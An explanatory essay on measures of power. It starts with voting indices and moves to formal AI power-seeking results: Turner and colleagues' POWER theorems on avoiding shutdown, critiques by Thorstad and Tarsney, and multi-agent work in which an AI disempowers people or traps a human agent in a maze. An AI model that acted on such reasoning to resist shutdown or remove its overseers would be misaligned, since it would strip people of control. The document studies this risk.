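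Under majority rule with five voters, each voter is pivotal when the other four split evenly, which they do in 6 of 16 ways. Each voter's measure is 3/8, so the total is 1.875. If one of the five were a dictator, only that voter would ever be pivotal, and the total would be 1. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) proves that majority rule gives the largest total of any rule. In the queue that defines the Shapley-Shubik index, exactly one member turns the coalition from losing to winning, so the total is 1 under any rule.

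Counting only pivotal voters may understate influence. When three voters agree unanimously under majority rule, the Banzhaf measure credits none of them, though all three helped to produce the result. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) gives partial credit in such cases. If one of the three had switched sides, the result would still have stood by two votes to one. Each voter is pivotal in two of the three ways this could happen, and so gets a credit of 2/3 for the unanimous vote.

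### The Mediterranean bloc

In the late 1990s political scientists were arguing over whether power indices suited the European Union. The Council of Ministers then had fifteen members with 87 votes in total, and a proposal needed 62 to pass. Italy had 10 votes, Spain 8, and Greece and Portugal 5 each. Lane and Mæland had calculated what would happen if these four countries always voted as a bloc. The countries' separate Banzhaf indices added up to 0.322 (misprinted as 0.332 in the exchange that followed), while the bloc's index was 0.247. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, who opposed using indices for the EU, asked why governments would ever form a bloc if it reduced their power.

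Felsenthal and Machover replied that these figures were shares. The four countries' unrescaled Banzhaf measures summed to 0.325, and the bloc's would be 0.355. Dividing these measures by the corresponding indices gives the sum of the measures for the whole Council.

| | Four separate votes | One bloc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediterranean members, Banzhaf index | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Mediterranean members, Banzhaf measure | 0.325 | 0.355 |
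| Other eleven members, Banzhaf measure | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| Whole Council, Banzhaf measure | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| Chance that a random proposal passes | 7.8% | 17.8% |

The bloc gains influence, but the other eleven members gain more, so the bloc's share falls. The others gain because 62 votes out of 87 is a high threshold. If every country tosses its own coin, the average proposal gets 43.5 votes, and most fail by too much for any one country's vote to change the result. A bloc supplies 28 votes on half of all proposals. On those proposals, the other eleven need 34 of their 59 votes, which is close to an even split, so a single country is much more likely to decide the outcome. The bloc also gets a veto, since the others can't reach 62 without it.

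Still, the comparison between 0.325 and 0.355 is less reliable than it looks, because Italy and Spain can both be pivotal in the same vote, and adding their measures counts that vote twice. In the six-member Council of 1958, the measures for France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125, but as a bloc the three would have scored 0.75. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the sum is a meaningful measure of the group's joint influence. They later showed that joining a bloc can benefit its members even when the bloc's power is below the sum of their individual measures, and can harm them even when it is above.

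One of their other examples avoids this problem because it follows a single voter. A company has one shareholder with 6 shares, another with 5, and five with 1 each, and a proposal needs 11 votes. The largest shareholder buys out one of the smallest. The buyer's Banzhaf measure rises from 0.516 to 0.531, but their Banzhaf index falls from 0.478 to 0.472 because the remaining small shareholders gain proportionally more. A small shareholder is pivotal only when the largest shareholder votes yes, the holder of 5 shares votes no, and all the other small shareholders vote yes. The buyout reduces the number of those others from four to three, which doubles each small shareholder's chance of being pivotal from 1/64 to 1/32.

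The index can also rise when influence falls. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten existing members lost influence. Ireland lost less than most, so its Banzhaf index went up. Turnovec and colleagues describe a committee with weights 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 9, in which the largest member stops using one of its six votes. That member's Banzhaf measure falls from 9/16 to 8/16, but its Banzhaf index rises from 9/19 to 1/2. Its Shapley-Shubik index falls, as one would expect, from 0.55 to 0.5.

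### From majority to unanimity

When a committee of three switches from majority rule to unanimity, its members remain interchangeable. Any share measure that treats identical members alike therefore assigns each of them a third both before and after the switch.

| Each member's score, unless stated | Majority | Unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
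| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Power to prevent action | 1/2 | 1 |
| Power to initiate action | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Chance that a random motion passes (whole committee) | 1/2 | 1/8 |

If all three voters toss coins, a motion passes in four of the eight possible votes under majority rule but in only one under unanimity. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, called this fraction "the power of a collectivity to act". It is the number of winning coalitions divided by the number of possible coalitions.

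Coleman also split a member's influence into two parts. The power to prevent action is the chance that the member is pivotal, given that the motion passes. The power to initiate action is the chance that the member is pivotal, given that it fails. Under unanimity, a motion passes only if all three members support it, so any of them could have stopped it, and each has a power to prevent action of 1. The motion can fail in seven ways, and a given member is pivotal in only one of them, when the other two both vote yes, so each has a power to initiate action of 1/7.

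Whether the switch weakened the members depends on what they want. Someone who fears change now has a guaranteed veto, while someone who wants change has lost most of their ability to bring it about. The Banzhaf measure combines Coleman's two measures by taking their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller one. (For 1 and 1/7 it is 2 ÷ (1 + 7), or 1/4.)

The Banzhaf measure can therefore stay the same when Coleman's measures change. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) gives an example that amounts to three members with weights 4, 2 and 1. A random motion passes 62.5 per cent of the time with a quota of 3 and 37.5 per cent of the time with a quota of 5. In both cases the Shapley-Shubik values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Banzhaf measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Yet with a quota of 3 the largest member can pass anything alone, while with a quota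 of 5 it can block anything alone but needs another member to pass anything. As the quota rises from 3 to 5, its power to initiate action falls from 1 to 0.6, and its power to prevent action rises from 0.6 to 1.

In the EU Council, most decisions need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Petróczy and Csató find that 13.2 per cent of possible coalitions win under these rules. By changing the two thresholds, the EU could raise this to 30.1 per cent without changing any country's Shapley-Shubik index by more than 5.5 per cent of its value. The Council would then be more than twice as likely to pass a random proposal, but someone who looked only at countries' shares of power would hardly notice. Petróczy and Csató don't assume that a higher figure is better, since decisions may be less stable when more combinations of countries can win.

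Coleman found that the UN Security Council had almost no power to act under its original rule and even less after its enlargement. Ignoring abstentions, the chance that a random resolution passes fell from 2.8 to 2.6 per cent. The Banzhaf measure of an elected seat rose slightly at the same time, so a body can lose power to act while some of its members gain influence.

### Penrose's square root law

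Among equal voters, each person's influence shrinks as the body grows, though nobody falls behind anybody else. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, derive Penrose's estimate of this influence step by step. Take an odd number of voters, N = 2j + 1, who decide by majority. Any 2j of them can vote in 2²ʲ ways, and (2j)! ÷ (j!)² of these are the even splits that leave the last voter pivotal, so:

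Banzhaf measure of each voter = (2j)! ÷ ((j!)² × 2²ʲ)

Stirling's approximation for large factorials turns this into 1/√(πj), or about √(2/(πN)).

| Voters | Banzhaf measure of each | Total | Share of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 1.875 | 1/5 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 8.0 | 1/101 |
| 10,001 | 0.0080 | 79.8 | 1/10,001 |

When the body grows about a hundredfold, from 101 to 10,001 voters, each voter's influence falls to a tenth, total influence rises tenfold, and each voter's share of the total falls to about a hundredth. Individual influence falls at the same rate as the chance that someone stepping left or right at random is back at the start after N steps, which is proportional to 1/√N.

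Życzkowski and Słomczyński apply Penrose's square root rule for delegates to the EU Council. They give each state a voting weight equal to the square root of its population, then choose the quota that brings each state's Banzhaf index closest to its weight. For 27 states this quota is 61.5 per cent, and it gives all citizens of the Union practically equal influence. Journalists called the scheme the Jagiellonian Compromise.

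Kirsch emphasises in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* that the square root depends on citizens making up their minds independently. Under Straffin's assumption of a common probability, a voter's chance of being pivotal is 1/N. In an electorate of a million that is one in a million, compared with about one in 1,250 if voters toss coins. The delegate's power should then be proportional to population itself. Petróczy and Csató reach the same conclusion from a model in which people in the same country tend to think alike, so they compare each country's Shapley-Shubik index with its share of the EU's population. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that real voters aren't independent, but they prefer to leave the correlations out when designing a constitution because these differ from issue to issue and change over time.

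### Is the Banzhaf measure part of game theory anyway?

Turnovec and colleagues dispute Felsenthal and Machover's division, arguing that both indices can be read either way. Shapley's formula gives each player in a cooperative game a weighted sum of what they add to each coalition, and Banzhaf's does the same with equal weights. Either formula can be used to divide a prize, or to calculate a player's probability of being pivotal with no prize involved. They conclude that if the Shapley-Shubik index measures P-power, so does Banzhaf's. Dubey and Shapley's axioms for the Banzhaf measure also place it within the theory of cooperative games.

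Felsenthal and Machover agree that the mathematics carries over, because a voting rule has the same form as a simple game. But they think the numbers mean different things. In a game, a coalition worth 1 has one unit to divide among its members, while in a vote the 1 is only a label for "wins". In their view, the axioms don't strengthen the case for the Banzhaf measure, which the coin-tossing model already justifies. Abizadeh and Vetta also consider the axioms that separate the two indices unnecessary or ad hoc.

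Turnovec and colleagues are right mathematically, but the Banzhaf measure is a poor way to divide a prize. With three members, it would give each of them half the prize under majority rule and leave a quarter of the prize over under unanimity. Turnovec and colleagues fix this by choosing weights that make the payments add up to the whole prize, which turns the measure back into the Banzhaf index.

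They also doubt that the power of a committee as a whole depends on its voting rule. A committee has the same authority to choose between a proposal and the status quo whatever its quota. So they disagree with Coleman about whether leaving things as they are counts as exercising power. Coleman's examples of public nuisances, such as water pollution, suggest that it often doesn't. People who can't agree to stop the pollution go on suffering from it, even if their rules formally let them choose.

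However one interprets the Shapley-Shubik index, its total is the same under every voting rule. In Straffin's model, let f(p) be the chance that a motion passes when every member votes yes with probability p. If p rises slightly, the chance of passing rises by that amount times the sum of the members' chances of being pivotal, so that sum is the slope of f. The total of the Shapley-Shubik index is the average of this slope over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is always 1 because f rises from 0 to 1 under every rule. The total of the Banzhaf measure is the slope at p = 1/2, which depends on the rule. For three members, it is 1.5 under majority rule, where f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, and 0.75 under unanimity, where f(p) = p³.

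The Shapley-Shubik index therefore doesn't change when the committee switches to unanimity, even when interpreted as a probability. The members become less likely to be pivotal on evenly contested motions and more likely to be pivotal on popular ones, which each can now veto. At p = 0.9, the average number of pivotal members rises from 0.54 to 2.43. Averaged over all values of p, the gains and losses cancel exactly.

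## How does average optimal value measure an AI's power?

A power index leaves out goals, but a prediction of how an AI agent will behave has to include them, and researchers often don't know what they will be. Averaging over many possible goals avoids the need to know the agent's actual goals, since an agent with a high average is in a good position to achieve many of the goals it might have.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; usually cited in its 2021 conference version) gave this idea the form that most later work uses. It follows philosophers who think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so its measure is of power-to.

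### From one goal to many

In the paper's main example, a robot stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other two lead to rooms that the robot can never leave, each with an upper and a lower place. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay in either place indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower place indefinitely, but whenever it visits the upper one, it must go back down at the next step.

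Suppose the robot is in the lower place on the right, and its goal gives it a reward of 0.3 for each step there and 0.8 for each step in the upper place. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. The robot's best policy is to move up and stay there. It collects 0.3 now and 0.8 at every later step, and the weights on the later steps (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on) add up to 9:

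0.3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.5

This is the *optimal value* of the robot's state for this goal. If the robot stayed where it was, it would collect only 3.

Now suppose we know nothing about the robot's goal. We can represent our ignorance by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely and each state's reward independent of the others. A robot that has shut down has only one reward to collect, which averages 1/2. A robot in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two places. The better of two random numbers is below x only if both are, which has probability x², so on average it is

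∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

The *average optimal value* of the lower place on the right is therefore 1/2 for the current step plus 9 × 2/3 for later steps, or 6.5. For the shutdown state it is 1/2 + 9 × 1/2, or 5.

Turner and colleagues saw two problems with using these numbers as a measure of power. The robot gets credit for the reward in its present state, which it can no longer do anything about. The numbers also grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. With a factor of 0.99 the shutdown state scores 50, and with 0.999 it scores 500, though the robot is just as helpless. So they subtract the present reward and divide by the total weight on the later steps, which is γ/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. They call the result POWER:

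POWER of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of (optimal value − present reward)

POWER is the average reward per future step an agent could expect by acting as well as possible, with nearer steps counting for more. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3 for the right-hand room and (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 for shutdown.

The left-hand room shows why the discount factor γ still matters. Its lower place has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a robot that cares about little beyond the next step, because the robot can go to whichever place is better. It is close to 7/12 for a robot that cares almost equally about all future steps, because the robot can spend only every other step in the upper place.

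An agent that can reach any of k states in one step and stay there has a POWER of k/(k + 1), by the same integral with xᵏ in place of x².

| States the agent can settle in | POWER |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

POWER cannot exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment. An agent that goes from ten options to a thousand gains only 0.09, about half of what the robot gains by having two places to choose from instead of one. POWER is therefore more useful for ranking two positions than for measuring the gap between them.

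A destroyed agent still has a POWER of 1/2, because whatever follows its destruction happens to serve some of the goals in the average well. Penrose subtracted the half that a powerless voter scores by luck, but Turner and colleagues do not subtract the equivalent half from POWER. This doesn't affect comparisons between two positions of the same agent, but it means that POWER is not a measure of how much control an agent has.

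An older measure, *empowerment*, doesn't have this problem. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world n steps later. If nothing happens by chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, so a destroyed agent, which can reach only one, scores zero. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. They also give an example of two positions that have equal empowerment at every n, although the agent can choose its early and late states independently in only one.

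### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In the paper's terminology, an action seeks POWER if it leads on average to states with more POWER than an alternative action would. The agent need not want power for its own sake or have any concept of it.

Which states have more POWER depends on which goals we average over. If every goal rewarded only being switched off, shutdown would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues rearranged rewards among states to get a result that didn't depend on a favourable choice of goals.

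If a goal rewards only the two places on the left, the robot should go left. If we swap the reward of each place on the left with that of its counterpart on the right, the robot should go right. The same swap turns every goal that favours left into a different goal that favours right, because the robot can do on the right whatever it can do on the left, with the places relabelled. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

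The reverse isn't true, because the robot can stay in the upper place only on the right. Suppose the upper right place is worth 1, the lower left 0.8 and everywhere else nothing. A robot that cares about the long run goes right and gets 1 at every step. After the swap, the upper left is worth 1 and the lower right 0.8. The robot can be in the upper left only half the time, for an average of 0.5, so it should still go right.

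In general, suppose two choices each open up a region that the agent can't reach any other way. If the first region contains a relabelled copy of the second, then the first choice is optimal for most goals. "Most" means that, for any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

A related theorem shows that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend not to settle in any given state. Suppose a robot could settle in shutdown or in nine other states, and exactly one of the ten is best for it. In nine out of ten rearrangements of the rewards among those states, the best one isn't shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends for good, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of lasting situations. Most goals therefore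 make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see exactly which one it is in, and it follows the best possible policy. One region must contain an exact copy of the other, and irregular chance events can prevent an exact match. Turner and colleagues point out that in real tasks the agent usually can't see the whole situation, and that trained systems rarely act optimally. They say the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

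Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. The paper describes a fork where one path has a POWER of 3/4 because it gives access to three states where the agent could settle. The other path has a POWER of 2/3 and leads directly to two of those three states. If all three states are equally likely to be the best, the second path is optimal two times out of three, because it reaches those two states sooner.

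### The other people in the building

A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker, so the robot's model treats everyone else as part of the environment. Suppose a technician stands at the door of the right-hand room and, half the time, switches the robot off as it tries to go in. The robot's expected POWER from trying is then 7/12, halfway between 2/3 (if it gets in) and 1/2 (if it is switched off). If the technician no longer stopped it, its expected POWER would be 2/3, whether the robot had locked her in a cupboard, killed her or persuaded her to let it pass, or she had retired.

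The robot's POWER therefore depends on what the technician will do, but it doesn't compare the robot's position with hers. It also isn't a share of a fixed total, so a rise in the robot's POWER doesn't imply a fall in hers. To find out whether hers fell, we would have to calculate it separately, treating the robot as part of her environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

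### Which goals, and which states?

The rearrangement argument avoids having to pick one distribution of goals, but it counts every rearrangement equally, although designers don't choose an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but argue that it may still be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

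The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) gives an example that replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The robot can move freely among these states but can never leave, and it only counts sheep there. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most goals.

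Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead realise that all the dream states are much the same, and treat Dreamland like shutdown, we can't infer much about shutdown from the model representing it as a single state.

Dreamland is also a problem for POWER as a measure. With nine dream states and independent random rewards, a robot in Dreamland has a POWER of 9/10, well above the 2/3 it would have in the right-hand room. If we decide that no sensible goal would distinguish between the nine states and give them all the same reward, its POWER falls to 1/2. The score's accuracy therefore depends on how well someone judges which differences between states could matter to an agent.

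Another difficulty is that POWER assumes the agent always finds the best policy. It would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because there is a policy on which you buy the winning ticket. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example agent can end up in any of five final states, two of which it can reach only through actions it is very unlikely to discover. With uniform random rewards and a long horizon, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can find three of the states, and 5/6 once it can find all five, so it gains power by learning even if its environment stays the same.

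The revision matters when the agent is a person. Oberman's driver came to rely on an AI system for directions and no longer knows the route home. The driver's POWER falls under the revised definition but not under the original, which counts the best route whether or not the driver knows it.

### From the theorem to a catastrophe

Thorstad mainly objects to using such theorems to argue that AI threatens humanity's existence. That argument works only if many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove only that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. An agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a disaster. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others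 to interact with.

He adds that POWER corresponds to none of the three kinds of human disempowerment that Bales distinguishes. These are disenfranchisement (losing influence over the course of civilisation), incapacitation (losing the capacity to build a flourishing life) and domination (falling under illegitimate power). A robot could have high POWER whether or not people suffered any of them.

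In his 2026 paper, Thorstad puts more weight on the claim that we learn little about a real agent by rearranging its goals. A robot that values shutdown at 3, each place on the left at 2 and each place on the right at 1 will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make it do something else, but they matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had those values the other way round, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to harm her.

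One reply is that training an AI system is less reliable than bringing up a child. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would instil different goals in a trained system, and that most settings would therefore produce systems that seek power. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument. He is right that the 2021 theorem can't supply one, since its model doesn't include training, but for the same reason the theorem can't show that training will produce safe goals. His own evidence that it will is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an older chatbot, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This shows that the chatbot could recognise an atrocity when asked about one, but not how a more capable system would behave when it had something to gain.

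In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the theorem, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend). He objects that the post unrealistically treats a reward function as the goal an agent pursues. He now thinks of reward in training as something that strengthens or weakens whatever the system just did. On that view, a trained system need not pursue reward at all. His follow-up with Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and covers many ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

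Turner's caution and most of Thorstad's objections concern what agents will do. They don't undermine the definition of POWER as a description of what an agent could do, which is all that measuring disempowerment requires. Choosing the goals and the states remains a problem either way.

### Ranking positions by their lotteries

Tarsney tries to make fewer assumptions. He drops rewards that build up over time and considers an agent that makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches some final outcome. A complete plan for these choices gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a *lottery*. An agent's power depends on which lotteries it can choose.

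He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the lottery with the best average result, judged by its own goals. He knows almost nothing about those goals. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that no range of possible goals is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

Anna, Bob and Carol are each entered in a prize draw with equal chances of a holiday by the sea, in the mountains or in a city. Anna must accept the draw as it is. Bob may move some probability from the mountains to the sea. He can have the same lottery as Anna or choose others, so a random agent is more likely to choose his position than hers. This isn't certain, because an agent who prefers the mountains to the sea gains nothing from Bob's option. Carol may move ten percentage points from any destination to any other. Her position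 is better than Anna's for anyone with any preference among the destinations, so a random agent will almost certainly choose it over Anna's.

Tarsney's other two relations allow for relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do.

| Relation | Position A ranks above position B if | An agent with random goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and more | is more likely to choose A |
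| Interiority | A can improve on each of B's lotteries in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

One of his examples shows why permuted inclusion is weaker than it looks. Position B offers one lottery, with a 1/2 chance of the sea, 1/3 of the mountains and 1/6 of the city. Position A offers a choice of two lotteries, with chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) in the same order. If we swap the names of the sea and the mountains, A includes B's lottery and adds another. Yet anyone who prefers the sea to the mountains chooses B, and anyone who prefers the mountains chooses A, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either position.

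This approach treats destruction more naturally than POWER does. A destroyed agent has one lottery, which is whatever will happen without it. If it had survived, it could have had roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting, so survival ranks above destruction. Free information never leaves an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. If A beats B by interiority, any agent with preferences will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get A instead of B.

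None of the four relations can rank every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking would be adequate. Suppose a prize draw has four possible destinations. One position lets you strike out a destination, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Another lets you raise one destination's chance to 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected utility in each position for two kinds of people, and its last row gives the average if each destination's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

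| | Strike one out | Boost one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily pleased: three destinations worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one destination worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Uniform random values, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An easily pleased person wants to avoid the one bad result, and someone who is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good result. We can be completely ignorant of which destination is the odd one out and still predict what each of them will choose. A complete ranking must put one position above the other or call them equal. Whichever it does, there is a population of agents that will mostly choose otherwise, even though we have no idea which destinations they like. (Strictly, Tarsney's assumptions don't allow a population made up entirely of one type, but they do allow one as close to it as we like.)

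POWER always gives a complete ranking, but only once we have chosen a distribution of goals. With uniform random values, the two positions have exactly equal POWER, which is a poor guide to either sort of person. Tarsney also considers averaging, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give to that set. This needs no assumption about goals, but it also gives the two positions equal scores, at about 0.65.

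He thinks incompleteness matters less for an agent that could gain total power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an expected utility maximiser can do no better than total power, and nearly total power is nearly as attractive. Such an agent might take large risks to get it if its alternatives are poor. If AI systems instead have many rivals, nobody can hope to get close to total power, and seeking it has serious drawbacks, then we can predict little about what they will do from the usefulness of power.

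In 2026 the dispute is mostly about goals. Thorstad doesn't find it surprising that AI agents would seek a better position to achieve their aims, and Tarsney defends a version of the same claim. Both think that predicting more requires information about how an agent came to have its goals. Like POWER, Tarsney's sets of lotteries include no comparison with what other agents can do, and he leaves open when an agent seeking power for itself must also take it from others.

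## When do the two kinds of measure agree about who gains and who loses?

In the pizza example from Tarsney, all the friends have total power at once because they defer to one another. No voting rule could represent this, because a rule can have only one dictator. A voter with a Banzhaf measure of 1 is pivotal however the others vote, and so is a dictator. The friends' power comes from one another's habits, so a measure that covers them has to account for what other people will actually do.

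### POWER with several players

Stavrianos took this step in the 2021 post *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, which grew out of a project Turner mentored. In the model, each player gets a randomly drawn goal. The players then act simultaneously, and each player's reward depends on everyone's actions and on that player's own goal. A player's *strategy* assigns an action, or a random choice among actions, to each goal the player might have.

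POWER of a player = the average, over the player's possible goals, of the best expected reward the player could get, given the other players' strategies

Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. You can get the most out of it if your teammates do everything you tell them to, and the least if they sabotage whatever you try. Usually their aims partly overlap with yours, and your POWER is somewhere in between. In the discussion below the post, Turner wrote that he had first thought of measuring power by what a player could get if everyone else worked against them, but had decided this wasn't quite right. By that standard the pizza friends would have almost no power, since the rest could overrule any one of them.

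Suppose four friends are choosing one of ten pizzas, and each friend's rewards for the ten are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If the others defer, each friend can get the best of the ten, so each has a POWER of 10/11, or about 0.91. Then Dan, one of the four, starts insisting on anchovies every time, and the others still defer. They now get anchovies whatever they do, so their POWER drops to 0.5. Dan's stays at 0.91, because he could already have had any pizza he liked.

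### When players want opposite things

In a *constant-sum* game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. In poker without a house fee, for example, c = 0. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The proof is short. For any goal, the best reward a player could expect is at least what the player's actual strategy brings in. Averaging over goals gives:

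POWER of a player ≥ the player's average reward from their actual strategy

Now add this up over all the players. The right-hand sides sum to c, because the rewards always do, so total POWER is at least c. The two sides are equal for a player only if the player's strategy is already the best reply for every goal that might come up. The totals are therefore equal only if this is true of every player, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. (Strictly, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, since players may not know one another's goals.)

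The proof also shows that total POWER exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by correcting their own mistakes while the others played as before. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes that a perfect player would exploit.

Suppose a person and an AI system play matching pennies, a game that keeps the arithmetic easy. Each puts down a coin. The person wins 1 from the AI if the coins show the same face and loses 1 to it if they don't.

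| The person plays | The AI plays | Person's POWER | AI's POWER | Sum | Person's average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even mix | Even mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always heads | Even mix | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

If the person and the AI both mix heads and tails evenly, neither can do better than break even, so their POWER sums to 0. If both always play heads, the person wins every round, but the AI could win every round by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1.

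In the middle two rows, the AI switches from always playing heads to mixing heads and tails. The person's POWER falls from 1 to 0, while the AI's stays at 1 because its POWER already assumed that it would make the best reply. Stavrianos describes a general pattern in which playing better doesn't change your own POWER but reduces your opponents'. An AI system that learns to stop making mistakes can therefore disempower people without any rise in its own POWER.

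The last row is an exception. The AI now wins every round, yet the person's POWER is back up to 1, because an AI that always plays tails is easy to beat. Better play reduces an opponent's POWER only if it is also harder to exploit. POWER gives the person full credit for a winning reply whether or not they ever notice it, just as it credits a driver with a route they have forgotten. Turner and colleagues' revised definition, which counts only policies that the agent knows, would remove that credit.

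Dividing each player's POWER by the total would give shares that add up to 1. The Banzhaf index is calculated from the Banzhaf measure in the same way, and it has the same drawback, which is that the shares don't change when every player's power falls by the same proportion. In the second row of the table, each player's share would be one half, and it would still be one half if both had half as much to win.

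In a constant-sum game that starts and ends at equilibrium with the same c, the theorem implies that any gain in POWER is matched by losses of equal total size. For example, suppose both players mix evenly, and then the AI gets a camera that lets it see the person's coin before choosing. It can now win every round, so its POWER rises from 0 to 1 and the person's falls from 0 to −1. With more than two players, though, the theorem doesn't determine who loses, and it might be another AI system.

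### Goals that are neither opposed nor shared

Stavrianos placed constant-sum games at one end of a spectrum and games in which all players have the same rewards at the other. He suspected that when rewards are the same, each player's POWER would be as high as it could be with the others' full cooperation, so nobody's power would reduce anyone else's.

This isn't true in general, because the players may fail to coordinate. Suppose lunch together is worth 1 to each of two colleagues at the river café and 0.5 at the station café, while lunch alone is worth nothing. If both habitually go to the station, neither gains by going to the river alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5, though it could be 1. The conjecture holds if the players settle on the best joint choice. Otherwise, people and a perfectly aligned AI system could both have less power than they might, without either having taken it from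 the other.

In most of the interesting cases, an AI system's goals are neither the same as people's nor the opposite. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated this case with two agents in a small maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They computed the human agent's best policy for each of many random goals while the AI agent moved at random. Then they froze the human's policies and found the AI's best reply to each, to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison. Finally, they calculated each agent's average future reward from every combination of positions in the maze.

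The human agent's score in this set-up measures how well the human's old habits work once the AI has adapted to them. It isn't quite POWER in Stavrianos's sense, which would measure the best the human could do.

Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were statistically unrelated. With the human agent in the same place, its score was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where the AI had more ways to go. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' scores across all combinations of positions, where −1 would mean the scores were perfectly opposed and 0 that they were unrelated.

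| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI agent scored highest in exactly the positions from which it could trap the human in the maze's dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared rather suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

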